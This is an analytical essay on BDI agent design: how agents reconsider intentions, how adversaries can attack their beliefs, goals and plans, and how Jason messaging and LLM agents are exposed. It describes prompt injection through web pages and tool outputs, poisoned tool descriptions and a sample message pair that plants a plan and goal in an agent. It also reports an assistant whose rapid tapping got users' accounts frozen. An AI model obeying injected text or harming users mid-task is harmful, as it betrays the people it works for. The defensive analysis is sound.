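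In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack had earlier repeated Kinny and Georgeff's work in a richer Tileworld. Her agents had to watch their fuel, could build stockpiles and earned more for tiles that matched a hole's shape, so they had more to deliberate about. They also used a filter like IRMA's instead of reconsidering on a timetable. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at each of 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks per combination, for a total of 7,854 trials.

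The most committed agent was more effective than the least committed one at every rate of change, but never by more than about 0.11. The lead was small in slow worlds, where the agent has few new options to consider and plenty of time to consider them. It grew as the world sped up and delays for thinking did more harm, then shrank again. Pollack attributes the decline to missed opportunities, which matter more when the agent can complete only a small share of its tasks. The difference was not statistically significant in the slowest world, where scores varied widely, or in the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything.

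Commitment always helped in Pollack's experiment but could hurt in Schut and Wooldridge's. The likely reason is the time deliberation takes. Commitment helps largely by saving that time, so a cautious agent loses nothing by reconsidering when planning takes no time. A designer should therefore measure the agent's deliberation time before choosing how firmly it should keep to its plans.

### Letting the agent decide when to deliberate

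In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments and in Pollack's, the designer fixed the reconsideration policy in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could adjust it while running. They added a function to the control loop that decides, after each belief update, whether to deliberate or take the next action in the current plan. An ideal function would trigger deliberation exactly when it would change the agent's intentions.

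Their function treats deliberation as one more action and compares its estimated value with that of carrying on. In Tileworld, this means the agent carries on if d < a/n and deliberates otherwise, where d is the distance to the hole it is heading for, a is the average distance from the agent to all squares on the grid, and n is the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. With d = 8 and a = 10, it carries on after one new hole, since 8 < 10, and deliberates after two, since 8 > 5.

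This adaptive agent beat both fixed policies at every rate of change when planning took no time. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It became less committed to its plans as the world changed faster and as planning took longer. The second result is surprising, since slow planning seems a reason to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen in the world during a long planning period, so the agent does better by replanning sooner.

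These comparisons don't show how far the agents fall short of optimal play. Simari and Parsons approached that question in 2004 with Markov decision processes, which compute the best action for every state. A grid of n by n squares has n² · 2^(n²) states, because the agent can be on any square and each square may or may not hold a hole. That is 4,608 states for a 3 by 3 grid and more than 10^16 for a 7 by 7 grid, so they had to use approximations, such as an agent that sees only the three nearest holes. On the 7 by 7 grid, the best approximation beat the adaptive BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better in slow worlds and never did worse. Their results, which they call preliminary, suggest that a BDI agent is a reasonable choice when the problem is too large to solve exactly.

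In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani objects that Schut and Wooldridge's test is arbitrary, since it ignores how much the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. He also criticises timetables like Kinny and Georgeff's, because the reason to reconsider is that something has changed, not that time has passed. Pollack and Ringuette's original rule did respond to change. It reopened deliberation if a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set margin, but that works only where options come with a score. Comparing the overall value of the options would work anywhere, but it takes almost as much work as the deliberation it is meant to save.

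Cariani therefore proposes to compare options on single features that affect their value and that the agent can know at almost no cost. He calls these known determinants. An option that conflicts with the current plan reaches deliberation if, for at least one determinant dᵢ,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ,

where τᵢ is a threshold set separately for each determinant. Suppose the courier's determinant is how early it arrives and the threshold is 10 minutes. At 11:03 it learns that the bridge has closed. If it drives on and turns back at the bridge, it will arrive at 12:20, and if it turns back at once, at 11:56. The difference is 24 minutes, so the courier deliberates about the ring road. Had turning back saved only 5 minutes, it would have driven on without further thought.

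The proposal fits the 1988 design well because it specifies the content of the filter override and ensures that the override takes less computation than deliberation. Cariani has not tested it in simulation and calls for experiments comparing it with the alternatives.

### When an opponent picks the moment

In all these experiments, the world changes regardless of what the agent does. In Pollack's, exogenous events occur at an average rate set by the experimenter. Schut and Wooldridge define dynamism as a rate of change "independent of the activities of the agent", and they give their agent the statistics of that change, which stay the same throughout a run. Their agent also sees the whole grid correctly, so it never forms a false belief about a hole.

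An adversary can time its actions to exploit the agent's reconsideration policy. It can wait for a bold agent to commit to a plan and then block that plan, or act just after each check by an agent that reconsiders on a schedule. The adaptive agent estimates the number of new holes from the average rate, so it won't notice if an opponent makes most of the changes right after the agent deliberates. Cariani's rule reacts to features that are easy to detect, which may also be easy to fake. An opponent who knows the rule's thresholds could trigger deliberation at will, or keep each change too small to trigger it.

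The courier, an invented example, shows how this can go wrong when the opponent only sends messages. Both roads are open all morning, and the courier always believes the latest report about each. It is single-minded about both its route and the delivery. Each message reaches it five minutes' drive from the depot.

| Time | Where the courier is | Message | Routes it now believes are open | What it does | Arrival it expects |
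|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | On the main road | Bridge closed | Ring road | Turns back, reaches the depot at 11:10 and takes the ring road | 12:00 |
| 11:15 | On the ring road | Ring road flooded, bridge open | Bridge | Turns back, reaches the depot at 11:20 and takes the main road | 11:50 |
| 11:25 | On the main road | Bridge closed again | None | Drops the delivery | None |

At 11:25 the courier believes that delivery by noon is impossible, so its commitment strategy releases it from the commitment, even though it is 25 minutes from the clinic on an open road. The opponent did not change the roads or the courier's goals, and the 11:15 message was partly true, since the bridge was open. The courier met the standard that an agent should deliberate exactly when this will change its intentions, because it deliberated three times and changed its intentions each time.

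A blind courier that ignores the messages crosses the bridge and arrives at 11:30. If the 11:05 message had been true and no others had followed, the blind courier would have turned back at the bridge and arrived at 12:20, while the single-minded courier would have arrived at noon, just in time. The blind courier would have turned back because it is committed to the delivery and ignores only messages. A courier strictly and blindly committed to the route would have waited at the bridge.

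| | Three false messages | One true message at 11:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-minded courier | Never arrives | 12:00 |
| Blind courier | 11:30 | 12:20 |

Neither strategy is better in both cases, so the choice depends on how much the courier can trust its messages. With the earlier payoffs in minutes before noon, driving on has an expected payoff of 50q − 20, where q is now the probability that the bridge is open despite the message. Turning back at 11:05 has a payoff of 0, so driving on is better when q is above 0.4. The courier should turn back only if it thinks the message is more than 60 per cent likely to be true. If an opponent can send more messages later, turning back is worth less than this calculation suggests.

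The designer can also require stronger evidence for dropping the delivery than for changing the route. At 11:25 the courier believed it could no longer arrive by noon. Driving on to check the bridge would not have reduced its chance of meeting the deadline. The courier would have reached the bridge at 11:35, found it open and delivered the medicine at 11:50.

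## How to list attacks on the agent and trace their effects

Three messages were enough to stop the single-minded courier. To find such weaknesses before an opponent does, a designer needs a list of ways to interfere with an agent and a method for tracing each one through the control loop. The six attacks on agency that Swarup describes can serve as the list. He describes each in one sentence, so the designer still has to work out where it enters the loop and what effects remain afterward.

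### Six attacks on the courier

In the table, the courier is at the depot at 11:00 with the goal of delivering by noon, and both roads are open unless the example changes that. The steps come from Rao and Georgeff's interpreter.

| Attack | Where it enters the loop | The courier | What the courier's state contains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The adversary stops the agent's actions from succeeding | Execution | The opponent lowers a barrier as the courier reaches the bridge | The goal, a failed action and a true belief that the bridge is closed |
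| 2. It spoils the agent's planning | Option generation | The bridge really is closed, and the opponent has deleted the ring road recipe | The goal, true beliefs and no usable plan |
| 3. It steers the agent's desires and choice of goals | Deliberation | The opponent talks the courier into taking the long break instead | A different goal and a plan that achieves it |
| 4. It makes the agent think its desires are unachievable | Dropping what is impossible | A false report closes both roads for the day | A false belief that delivery is impossible, and no goal |
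| 5. It damages the way the agent forms beliefs | Taking in events | The opponent convinces the courier that the honest traffic office sends false reports | Beliefs that look normal but no longer follow the facts |
| 6. It leaves the agent only bad options | The world outside, before option generation | The opponent closes the bridge and charges a toll on the ring road that exceeds the courier's pay | True beliefs and a correctly chosen intention that leaves the courier worse off |

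Only attack 1 results in a failed action. After attack 3, the courier has a goal, carries out a plan for it and succeeds, so a designer who searched the logs for failures would find nothing. After attack 6, the courier has reasoned correctly from true beliefs.

Attacks 1 and 6 change the world, while attacks 2 to 5 change how the agent deliberates. To classify a new case, a designer can imagine replacing the agent, at the moment the attack takes effect, with a copy that has true beliefs, the original goals and the complete plan library. If the copy would do no better, the attack is on the world; otherwise, it is on deliberation. A copy that finds the barrier down at 11:15 could not reach the clinic by noon either, so that attack is on the world. Deleting the ring road recipe is an attack on deliberation, because a copy at the depot with the recipe restored would arrive at 11:50.

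This test helps when an opponent uses physical means to deceive. Suppose the opponent puts a false "bridge closed" sign beside the main road. The sign changes the world, but a copy of the agent with true beliefs would drive past it and deliver the medicine, so the sign belongs with the attacks on deliberation.

Attacks 4 and 5 are easy to confuse because both can involve false reports. Attack 4 needs one particular false belief, that the goal is out of reach. Attack 5 damages the process that produces beliefs, so its effects can continue after the adversary stops sending anything. An adversary can also combine them, as the opponent did by sending the courier three messages. The messages used misinformation, which Swarup counts under attack 5, and they made the courier give up, which is the result described in attack 4.

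Swarup uses the list to sort the harms that people fear from generative AI. Corrupting an AI tool that people use to plan their investments is attack 2. The "liar's dividend", in which a politician dismisses genuine evidence as an AI fake, is attack 5, because it makes true and false information harder to tell apart. He also applies the list to harms that nobody intends. A student who takes a programming course and then finds that AI has cut the demand for programmers is in the same position as a victim of attack 6. People who follow an AI system's advice uncritically plan worse, as in attack 2.

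Some of his placements are debatable, such as putting the erosion of trust in democracy under attack 6. If a citizen distrusts elections that are fair, a copy of that citizen with true beliefs would do better, which points to attack 5. If distrust has already led other people to stop voting, their behaviour is part of the citizen's environment and attack 6 fits. A designer therefore has to decide whose agency the model is about before using the list.

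The same event can also count as different attacks on two agents. For example, if a false flood warning persuades the bridge keeper to lower the barrier, this is attack 5 on the keeper and attack 1 on the courier.

### What the agent records when a plan fails

Working software shows the effects of an attack more exactly. Jason, the AgentSpeak implementation used for the courier's two plans, labels each failure so that the agent can respond to it. The label `action_failed` means the environment did not carry out an action. `no_relevant` means the agent has no plan for the goal, and `no_applicable` means it has plans but their conditions do not hold.

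The lowered barrier produces `action_failed`, but so would a breakdown of the courier's engine. The label `no_applicable` hides larger differences. Suppose the designer has rewritten the courier's two plans so that each requires a belief that its road is open. The courier then gets this label in all of the following cases:

- Both roads really are closed.
- Both roads are open, but the courier believes a false report that they are closed.
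- The bridge is closed, and somebody has deleted the ring road plan.

To tell these cases apart, a designer has to compare the courier's beliefs with the actual roads, and its plan library with an earlier copy. The courier cannot make either comparison from the label. None of Jason's standard labels indicates interference by another agent.

A Jason agent can also have a plan for handling failure. The simplest one for the courier is `-!deliver <- !deliver`, which makes it try again as long as some plan applies. This is sensible when failures are accidental, but if an opponent blocks every attempt, the courier will keep trying without ever recording that somebody is causing the failures.

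### How messages enter a Jason agent

An opponent can change the courier's beliefs, goals or plans by sending ordinary messages, without access to its program. Rao's original language did not cover communication. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) added it in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, with a rule for how each type of message changes the receiving agent.

A message has an identifier, a sender, a type and content. At the start of each reasoning cycle, before it looks at any events, the agent picks one message from its inbox. An acceptance function called SocAcc, for "socially acceptable", then takes the sender, type and content and returns true or false. If it returns true, the message takes effect. Otherwise, the agent discards it.

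| Type of message | Effect on the receiver | How an opponent could use it on the courier | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tell` | Adds a belief and records the sender as its source | Report that a closed bridge is open | 4 or 5, depending on the content |
| `untell` | Removes the sender as a source, and the belief too if it has no other source | Withdraw a true report that only the opponent had supplied | 4 or 5 |
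| `achieve` | Adds a goal | Ask the courier to rest | 3 |
| `unachieve` | Asks the receiver to drop a goal | Call off the delivery | 3 |
| `tellHow` | Adds a plan to the plan library | Supply a recipe for a slow detour | 2 |
| `untellHow` | Deletes a plan from the plan library | Remove the ring road recipe | 2 |

Messages can therefore carry all four attacks on deliberation. The current Jason documentation lists the same six types, several kinds of question, and a type called `signal`, which adds an event for the receiver to handle. A repeated signal creates a new event each time, so an opponent could use it to trigger the same plan repeatedly.

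An agent's exposure depends on SocAcc, a function the designer can write. In an early Jason manual, the default version returns true for every message, with the comment "docile and benevolent agent". The current software still includes the function, but its entry in Jason's *Class Agent* documentation does not specify what the default returns. A designer who expects an opponent should write the function explicitly. It can treat message types differently, for example by accepting reports from anyone and plans from nobody. A separate function, `killAcc`, determines whether another agent may shut this one down.

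Vieira and colleagues consider whether an agent that accepts orders still has any autonomy. They answer that a new goal does not dictate what the agent does, because its response depends entirely on the plans in its library. It might have a plan for refusing. This is a good defence against an opponent who can only send goals, but `tellHow` lets an opponent change the library too. The courier has no plan for resting, so an order to rest would achieve nothing by itself. An opponent can supply the plan first:

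```
.send(courier, tellHow, {+!rest <- wait_in_cafe(60).})
.send(courier, achieve, rest)
```

If the courier accepts both messages, it has one intention to deliver and another to rest for an hour. AgentSpeak allows it to hold both, and it works on them in turn. If it rests before the end of the trip, it arrives at 12:30 instead of 11:30.

An accepted message may not have the effect the opponent wants. Suppose the traffic office has told the courier that the bridge is open, and the opponent now sends `~open(bridge)`, where `~` marks a statement as false. Jason does not check beliefs for consistency by default, so the courier holds both beliefs. The bridge plan requires only that the courier believe `open(bridge)`, so the courier still takes the bridge and arrives on time. The opponent also cannot remove that belief with `untell`, which removes only the opponent's own name from the belief's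 list of sources.

The opposite lie works. If the opponent reports that a closed bridge is open, the bridge plan applies, and the courier drives to the bridge, has to turn back and arrives at 12:20. If the designer had written the condition as `not ~open(bridge)`, meaning that the courier has no belief that the bridge is closed, the courier would instead be vulnerable to a false report of closure, which would keep it off an open bridge. The courier in the three-message example was vulnerable to both lies because it always replaced its old belief with the latest report, a rule that a Jason programmer would have to add. It is therefore worth testing each condition in a plan against a false report in each direction.

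Contradictory beliefs cause problems even without an opponent. Jensen and Villadsen note in *Plan-belief Revision in Jason* that such beliefs can arise whenever agents of unknown reliability share information, and that an incorrect plan is sometimes the cause.

An opponent can also use questions. An agent that accepts a question about its plans for an event replies with all of them, which would show the opponent that the courier knows only two routes. Preparing the answer can take considerable computation. In Vieira and colleagues' rules, the agent handles only one message per cycle, and by default, according to the early manual, it takes the first one in the queue. An opponent who fills the inbox can therefore delay a true warning without sending any false statements. If the bridge is closed and the warning reaches the courier's beliefs after 11:10, the ring road is already too slow.

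An agent that asks another agent a question suspends the intention that needs the answer until a reply arrives, though it can continue with its other intentions. If the other agent never answers, the suspended intention may never resume. Current versions of Jason let the programmer set a deadline, after which Jason labels the failure `ask_failed`.

All these rules assume that the name on a message is correct. In Vieira and colleagues' model, the delivery system attaches the real sender's name. An opponent who could send messages under the traffic office's name could get them past an acceptance function that trusts the office, and could also withdraw the office's true reports. A designer who relies on SocAcc has to find out how the underlying network establishes who sent a message.

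### The same division in language-model agents

Many recent agents replace the plan library of a classical BDI agent with a large language model, a program trained to predict text. The model reads the user's request together with documents and the results of earlier actions, then proposes the next action, which other software carries out. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on such agents and sorts them by three stages called belief formation, intent generation and permission grant. It gives the number of papers surveyed as 87 in the introduction but 81 in the methods section.

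Their terms resemble those of the BDI model, but an "intent" here is a provisional plan that the system has not yet authorised. It is not a commitment in Bratman's sense.

At the belief stage, attackers plant text in the material the agent reads, and malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next. This is attack 5. At the intent stage, attackers rewrite a tool's description so that the agent prefers the tool or uses it when it should not. They also hide instructions in what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page. This is attack 2 if the agent keeps the user's goal but plans badly, and attack 3 if it starts to pursue the attacker's goal. Attackers have many opportunities, since one measurement that Shi and colleagues cite found more than 34,000 third-party tool endpoints in a single online store for agent tools.

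The permission stage has no equivalent in Swarup's list, because Swarup's adversary tries to make the agent less able to act. People who attack a language-model agent often want it to stay fully capable and use its powers for them. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it can use to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. A model of this kind of attack has to include the agent's permissions as well as its beliefs and plans. It also has to represent the user, because an action the agent completes successfully may harm the user's interests.

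Language-model agents are also harder to protect with an acceptance function. In Jason, a report and an order are different types of message, so an agent can accept one and refuse the other. A language model receives both as text. A web page about road conditions can contain the sentence "cancel the delivery", and the model may treat it as an instruction even though the user only asked for information. Shi and colleagues call this mixing of instructions and data a basic obstacle to filtering out these attacks.

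Many agents store notes between sessions, so a designer tracing an attack on such an agent has to follow it across sessions. The language model itself does not permanently learn what it reads in a prompt. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares it with older knowledge-based systems, which had a "Tell" operation for adding a fact to a permanent store. If a user writes in a prompt that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this in the current session, but the model itself does not change, so the next user gets no benefit. A lie in a prompt should likewise disappear when the session ends, unless the agent saves it in its notes. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how text from an external tool can distort an agent's reasoning, persist in its memory and later lead to an action nobody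 authorised.

Shi and colleagues also propose a score for deciding whether the agent may act:

(trust in the beliefs × trust in the intent) / risk of the action.

The system should carry out the action only if the score reaches a threshold. Shi and colleagues apply this rule to an incident from December 2025, when an assistant built into the Doubao AI Phone reportedly caused many users' accounts on the Chinese apps WeChat and Alipay to freeze. Users had asked it to grab tickets in flash sales, and it tapped the screen so fast that the apps flagged it as a malicious bot. There was no attacker, and the assistant had understood the request and had permission to tap, so the fault was in the plan. Shi and colleagues set trust in the beliefs at 1.0, trust in the intent at 0.9 × 0.2 because of the inhuman speed, and risk at 0.9, which gives a score of 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2.

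This example does not show that the score distinguishes good plans from bad ones. If both kinds of trust have a maximum of 1, as Shi and colleagues specify for beliefs, an action with a risk of 0.9 can score at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The system would therefore refuse even a perfectly trustworthy plan. The example is more useful as a trace, because it shows that the failure occurred in planning, while beliefs and permissions were in order.

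They also argue that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions. To prove this, they imagine an agent instructed to simulate another program and to delete the computer's root directory if and only if that program halts. A perfect checker would have to know whether any given program halts, which is impossible. The proof is sound, but it applies equally to conventional software and language models, so it does not support their contrast between the two. It also does not rule out checking a particular agent, such as the courier, whose designer can go through every combination of its two plans and handful of beliefs.

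Baek and colleagues offer a finer classification, based on 66 studies from 2022 to 2026. They label each threat with the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kind of agent on which researchers have tested it. For a false message to the courier, the labels would be the belief base, the channel between agents, integrity and a single agent. A threat can have several labels of each kind, which suits attacks that spread from one component to another. But the labels do not record the order of events. A designer still needs a trace through the loop to see that a false report first changed a belief, then made a plan applicable and then caused a wasted trip.

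Baek and colleagues also looked at which threats researchers have tested. In 22 experimental studies with public code or data, most of the evidence concerned attacks through prompts, memory and tools, usually on a single agent. Attacks that play out over a long time, or that involve people or complex groups of agents, received less attention. Baek and colleagues stress that this describes the studies they selected and does not prove a gap in the whole field. The studies also measured success in different ways, so a designer cannot directly compare their attack rates or use one as the probability that an attack on a different agent will work.

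### Whether cheap messages make mass attacks practical

Most of the six attacks require an adversary with much more control and computing power than its target. Swarup thinks this used to make attacks on whole populations impractical, but that generative AI has changed this for attacks 3 to 5 because it makes large volumes of customised messages easy to produce, and automated accounts can spread them. He expects the other attacks to become more feasible as attacks 3 to 5 become more common. The bridge keeper example shows how this could happen, since an adversary who can deceive the keeper does not need the strength to block the bridge.

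Swarup's argument is about the cost of producing messages. To succeed, an attack must also change what somebody believes, wants or does. Even in Jason, a message has to reach the front of the inbox, pass the acceptance function and match a condition in some plan before it affects an action. People can also ignore a message or distrust its source. Making messages cheaper to produce helps an adversary overcome some of these obstacles more than others.

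They help most when the target counts messages. Swarup mentions lawmakers, who respond to public concerns partly based on the messages they receive. A lawmaker who judges the strength of public feeling by the number of letters will form a false belief if a machine has written most of them, even if no single letter is persuasive. A Jason agent can have the same weakness. Vieira and colleagues describe a plan that applies only if two witnesses have reported the same thing. The program checks that two different names are attached to the belief but cannot check that the witnesses are independent, so an opponent with two accounts can satisfy the condition. When an agent relies on agreement between sources, the designer should ask how easily an opponent could create another source.

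A large volume of messages can also achieve attack 5 without convincing anyone of a particular falsehood. The liar's dividend depends only on people knowing that convincing fakes exist, which makes a genuine recording somewhat weaker evidence.

Attacks 3 and 4 are harder, because the adversary has to get a person to want something different or give up a goal. Customised messages may do this better than a standard text, but their low price does not make them more persuasive. A model of a whole population should therefore have separate parameters for how many messages the adversary sends, how many of them people read, and how often reading one changes a goal. Suppose an adversary sends a million messages, people read one in ten, and one reading in 10,000 leads somebody to abandon a goal. The campaign then changes ten people's goals. Sending ten times as many messages would change a hundred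 people's goals if people still read one in ten despite the extra volume.

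## Why the model has no place for attacks on deliberation

After three false messages, the courier had a false belief, no goal, and no record that somebody had caused this. Swarup traces gaps of this kind to the BDI model and to Bratman's theory behind it. The argument can be made more exact using Rao and Georgeff's 1995 specification, in which other agents appear only as chance events. Fixed functions produce the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent has no direct control over these states and no beliefs about the functions. A lie can therefore leave the agent in the same state as true news. Some of the best evidence against this argument comes from Rao and Georgeff's own earlier work.

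### The adversary as weather

Rao and Georgeff's decision tree has choice nodes for the agent and chance nodes for the environment, but no nodes for another agent's choices. A designer who thinks an opponent may close a bridge has to model the closure as an event with a probability, just as for a storm.

The tree can still represent a simple opponent because it allows conditional probabilities. Suppose the opponent watches the depot and closes the bridge whenever the courier sets out for it. The designer can set the probability of an open bridge, given that choice, to zero, and the courier will correctly take the ring road. But unlike a storm, the opponent can notice this and move the barrier to the ring road. The probabilities in the tree are then wrong, and the courier cannot work out new ones because they depend on the opponent's goal, which the tree leaves out.

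The maximin rule prepares the courier for the worst event in the tree, but not for a move the designer left out. It also makes the courier easy to predict, since the courier takes the ring road every day.

Guarantees about speed can depend on the same assumption. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, derived an upper limit on how long PRS takes to notice an event:

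delay = p / (1 − nt),

where p is the longest time a basic action takes, t is the longest time PRS needs to find the plans for one event, and n is the largest number of events per second. Suppose p is 0.1 seconds and t is 0.01 seconds. The limit is 0.2 seconds at 50 events per second and 1 second at 90. At 100 events per second, the guarantee no longer holds. On a space shuttle, n depends on the machinery, but an opponent who can create events can choose n.

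BDI designers can model opponents differently, as Rao had done a year before the 1995 paper. Rao and Murray (1994), in *Multi-Agent Mental-State Recognition and its Application to Air-Combat Modelling*, give algorithms that let simulated fighter pilots infer what their opponents believe, want and intend. In their example, two blue aircraft meet two red ones. The red pair can stay together and attack from one side (a cut-off intercept) or separate and attack from both sides (a pincer). The blue leader has recipes for recognising these manoeuvres and watches for the red pilots to carry out each step. If one red aircraft comes into range on the left and the other on the right, the blue leader concludes that the red leader wants to perform a pincer. This belief about an opponent's desire is a precondition of the blue plan that responds to it.

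Rao and Murray also say that simulated pilots that react to the enemy's movements without reasoning about its plans may be adequate for comparing tactics against one given enemy tactic, but do not adequately represent how real pilots decide.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the observer has correct and complete knowledge of the opponent's plans. A red pilot using an unfamiliar manoeuvre would escape recognition, and one who knew the blue side's plans could begin a pincer just to provoke the usual response. Even so, the example shows that BDI models need not treat an adversary as an impersonal part of the environment, as the 1995 specification does.

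A designer also has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. Swarup points out that people do some of their thinking with computers, which can be hacked. If the courier plans its route on a navigation device and the designer treats the device as part of the environment, the model represents a hack as another chance event, even though the opponent has attacked the courier's planning.

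### What the agent can control

According to Rao and Georgeff, the best actions in a suitable domain are "independent of the internal state of the system". This is no longer true once somebody interferes with the system. If an opponent has deleted the ring road recipe from the courier's plan library and the bridge is closed, the courier's best action may be to ask the depot for another route. The best action then depends on what is missing from the library as well as on the roads.

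Rao and Georgeff probably meant this point more narrowly. They use it to show that the system needs information about its environment, and they do not deny that it might also need information about itself.

They also write that the agent "has no direct control over its beliefs and desires", which is why they define commitment only for intentions. A courier can decide to keep an intention, but it cannot simply decide to keep believing that the bridge is open. The same is true of people, who usually control their beliefs indirectly, by choosing what to check. The 1995 loop makes such checks difficult because the agent drops impossible goals after it takes in new events and before it next generates options. A courier that hears the clinic is closed can therefore lose its goal before it has considered phoning the clinic.

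Other BDI software gives the agent more control over its own state. In PRS, as Georgeff and Ingrand describe it, a basic action can directly change the system's beliefs, goals or intentions. Boissier's lecture on Jason, *Multi-Agent Coordination* (2023), shows plans that add and remove beliefs, drop intentions and add new recipes. An agent can use these abilities to repair itself, but they also make it riskier to accept plans from others, because a plan received in a message can include an instruction to drop an intention.

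### Fixed functions and plans about reasoning

A lecture by McNeill (2013), in *Multi-agent Semantic Web Systems*, reduces the BDI loop to four functions, followed by executing the resulting plan.

| Function | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | Beliefs and the latest observation | New beliefs |
| Options | Beliefs and intentions | Desires |
| Deliberate | Beliefs, desires and intentions | New intentions |
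| Plan | Beliefs and intentions | A plan |

None of these functions takes another function as input. Suppose an opponent replaced the courier's revision function with one that accepts every report the opponent sends. This would affect everything the courier later believed and did, but no belief, desire or intention would record the replacement. The courier could come to believe that its revision function was damaged, but this would not change how it revised its beliefs unless the designer had provided for that case. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that some assumptions, such as those about sensor accuracy, may be implicit in the implementation. The agent cannot question these assumptions if they exist only in its program.

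PRS shows that a BDI system does not have to work this way. In the 1987 version that Georgeff and Lansky describe, the database can contain statements about the system itself, such as that it has a certain goal. Metalevel plans, which manage the system's own reasoning, can respond to these statements. For example, they choose between other plans or calculate how much longer the system can spend reasoning. When one copy of PRS receives a message from another, a plan typically determines whether the receiver acquires a belief, adopts a goal, changes its intentions or does nothing.

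Georgeff and Ingrand explain how PRS can do this and still react quickly. The interpreter has a fast default for every decision, and a metalevel plan overrides the default when the plan's conditions hold. One such condition is that the system has failed to achieve a goal. By default, PRS tries each applicable plan for a goal once and then drops the goal, but a metalevel plan can make it try again. *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) uses metalevel plans to represent whole strategies for deliberation.

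A pressure sensor jammed during the space shuttle test. Georgeff and Ingrand explain that if the copy of PRS that managed the sensors had answered a request for the pressure at once, it would have averaged the readings of the jammed sensor and the working one and reported an incorrect pressure of 207 psi. A metalevel plan made it investigate the disagreement first, so the agent could check the source of one of its beliefs.

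Its method of investigation was designed for accidents. The system waits a few seconds in case the disagreement is temporary. If one reading is then outside the normal range, it treats that sensor as faulty. Suppose the tank is leaking and a saboteur has locked one sensor at the normal 245 psi. The working sensor reads 170 psi, so the system discards the true reading and treats the alarm as false.

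PRS shows that a BDI agent can reason about its own reasoning. But its metalevel plans are stored with its other plans and rely on the same beliefs, so an opponent can attack them in the same ways. If someone deleted the plan that gives sensor checks priority, the system could go back to averaging the readings.

### A true report and a false one

At 11:05 the courier receives a report that the clinic has closed for the day. Suppose that in one case the clinic sent the report and it is true, while in the other an opponent forged it. The words, sender's name and arrival time are the same in both cases.

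| | True report | Forged report |
|---|---|---|
| What the courier receives | "The clinic is closed", from the clinic | "The clinic is closed", from the clinic |
| What it then believes | The clinic is closed | The clinic is closed |
| Its goal and intention | Dropped | Dropped |
| The actual clinic | Closed | Open and waiting for the medicine |

If the courier starts in the same state and makes no random choices, its functions must give the same results for the same inputs. The two cases differ only outside the courier. More deliberation would not help it tell them apart, because it would start from the same information.

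BDI logic can describe this difference from outside. The formula BEL(φ) ∧ ¬φ means that the agent believes φ and φ is false. But an agent that obeys the KD45 axioms cannot suspect this of its own present beliefs, because the axioms imply, for every φ,

BEL(BEL(φ) → φ).

In words, the agent believes that if it believes φ, then φ is true. The proof has two cases. If the agent believes φ, it also believes the weaker statement BEL(φ) → φ. If it does not believe φ, then by axiom 5 it believes that it does not, so it again believes the weaker statement. A courier that obeys these axioms can think that the traffic office is mistaken, or that it was itself mistaken yesterday, but not that it may now have a false belief about the clinic. Running software does not have to obey the axioms, but a designer who uses this logic to specify an agent that doubts itself will face this limit.

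*Communication Modalities* (Kuznets, 2024) reports a more general version of the indistinguishability argument for distributed systems, which are groups of agents that work together by exchanging messages. Some agents may be "byzantine", meaning that they can lie, break any rule of the system or have false memories. In this framework, an agent knows something only if it is true in every situation that would leave the agent with the same internal record. Kuznets and his colleagues proved that for every situation there is another in which the agent has the same record but none of the recorded events took place, and they compare the agent in that second situation to a brain in a vat. No agent in such a system can therefore know that any particular event happened, even if every agent is working correctly.

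Accurate timekeeping does not remove the problem. *The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) proves a similar result for agents with perfect clocks. In the second situation of its proof, every event in one agent's record is fake, and the other agents remain in their initial states.

This argument applies to any agent that can rely only on its own record, so it does not reveal a fault specific to the BDI model. A person who received the two reports about the clinic could not tell them apart either. To do better, an agent needs an extra assumption, and the standard one, which Kuznets gives, is that at most f agents are faulty. If f + 1 different agents then send the same message, at least one of them is working correctly, so the message is true. If f is 1, the courier needs two matching reports. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant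 Distributed Systems* (2023) also gives conditions under which an agent can conclude from its own history that other agents are faulty, again assuming a limit of f. The designer has to supply that limit, and an opponent who controls more than f agents can make it false.

The argument also depends on the genuine and forged reports arriving in the same way. In practice, a forged report may come from an unfamiliar sender, or the clinic may contradict it a few minutes later, and then the agent's design does matter. Rao and Georgeff's practical system explicitly represents only beliefs about the current state of the world. A report from the clinic and one from a stranger would both be stored as the fact that the clinic is closed, and the courier would lose the information about who sent it. The courier also drops the delivery goal. If the clinic denies the report at 11:10, the courier can correct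 its belief, but the basic loop has no step that restores the goal.

### Swarup's four observations

Swarup draws four conclusions from his thought experiment about an agent and an adversary. He presents them as requirements for a new theory and has not yet built a model that meets them.

Swarup's first conclusion is that agency fundamentally involves several agents. We can speak of one agent's agency, but the model must include others to show how it can lose that agency. These others may be organisations or overlapping groups, and each may be an ally or an adversary of the rest. Bratman extended his theory to small groups, but Swarup thinks neither the theory nor the BDI model can yet handle the general case. The air-combat work supports him. Rao and Murray let a pilot infer the intentions of individual opponents but leave the joint intentions of an enemy team for other work.

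Swarup also wants the theory to include the agent's cognition, meaning the processes by which it perceives, reasons and plans. Attacks 2 to 5 target these processes or the mental states they produce. A model that takes the processes for granted can show that the courier ended up with a bad plan, but not how somebody damaged its planning. PRS partly meets this need because it represents some of its own decisions, but the designer must still specify which parts of its reasoning an opponent could change.

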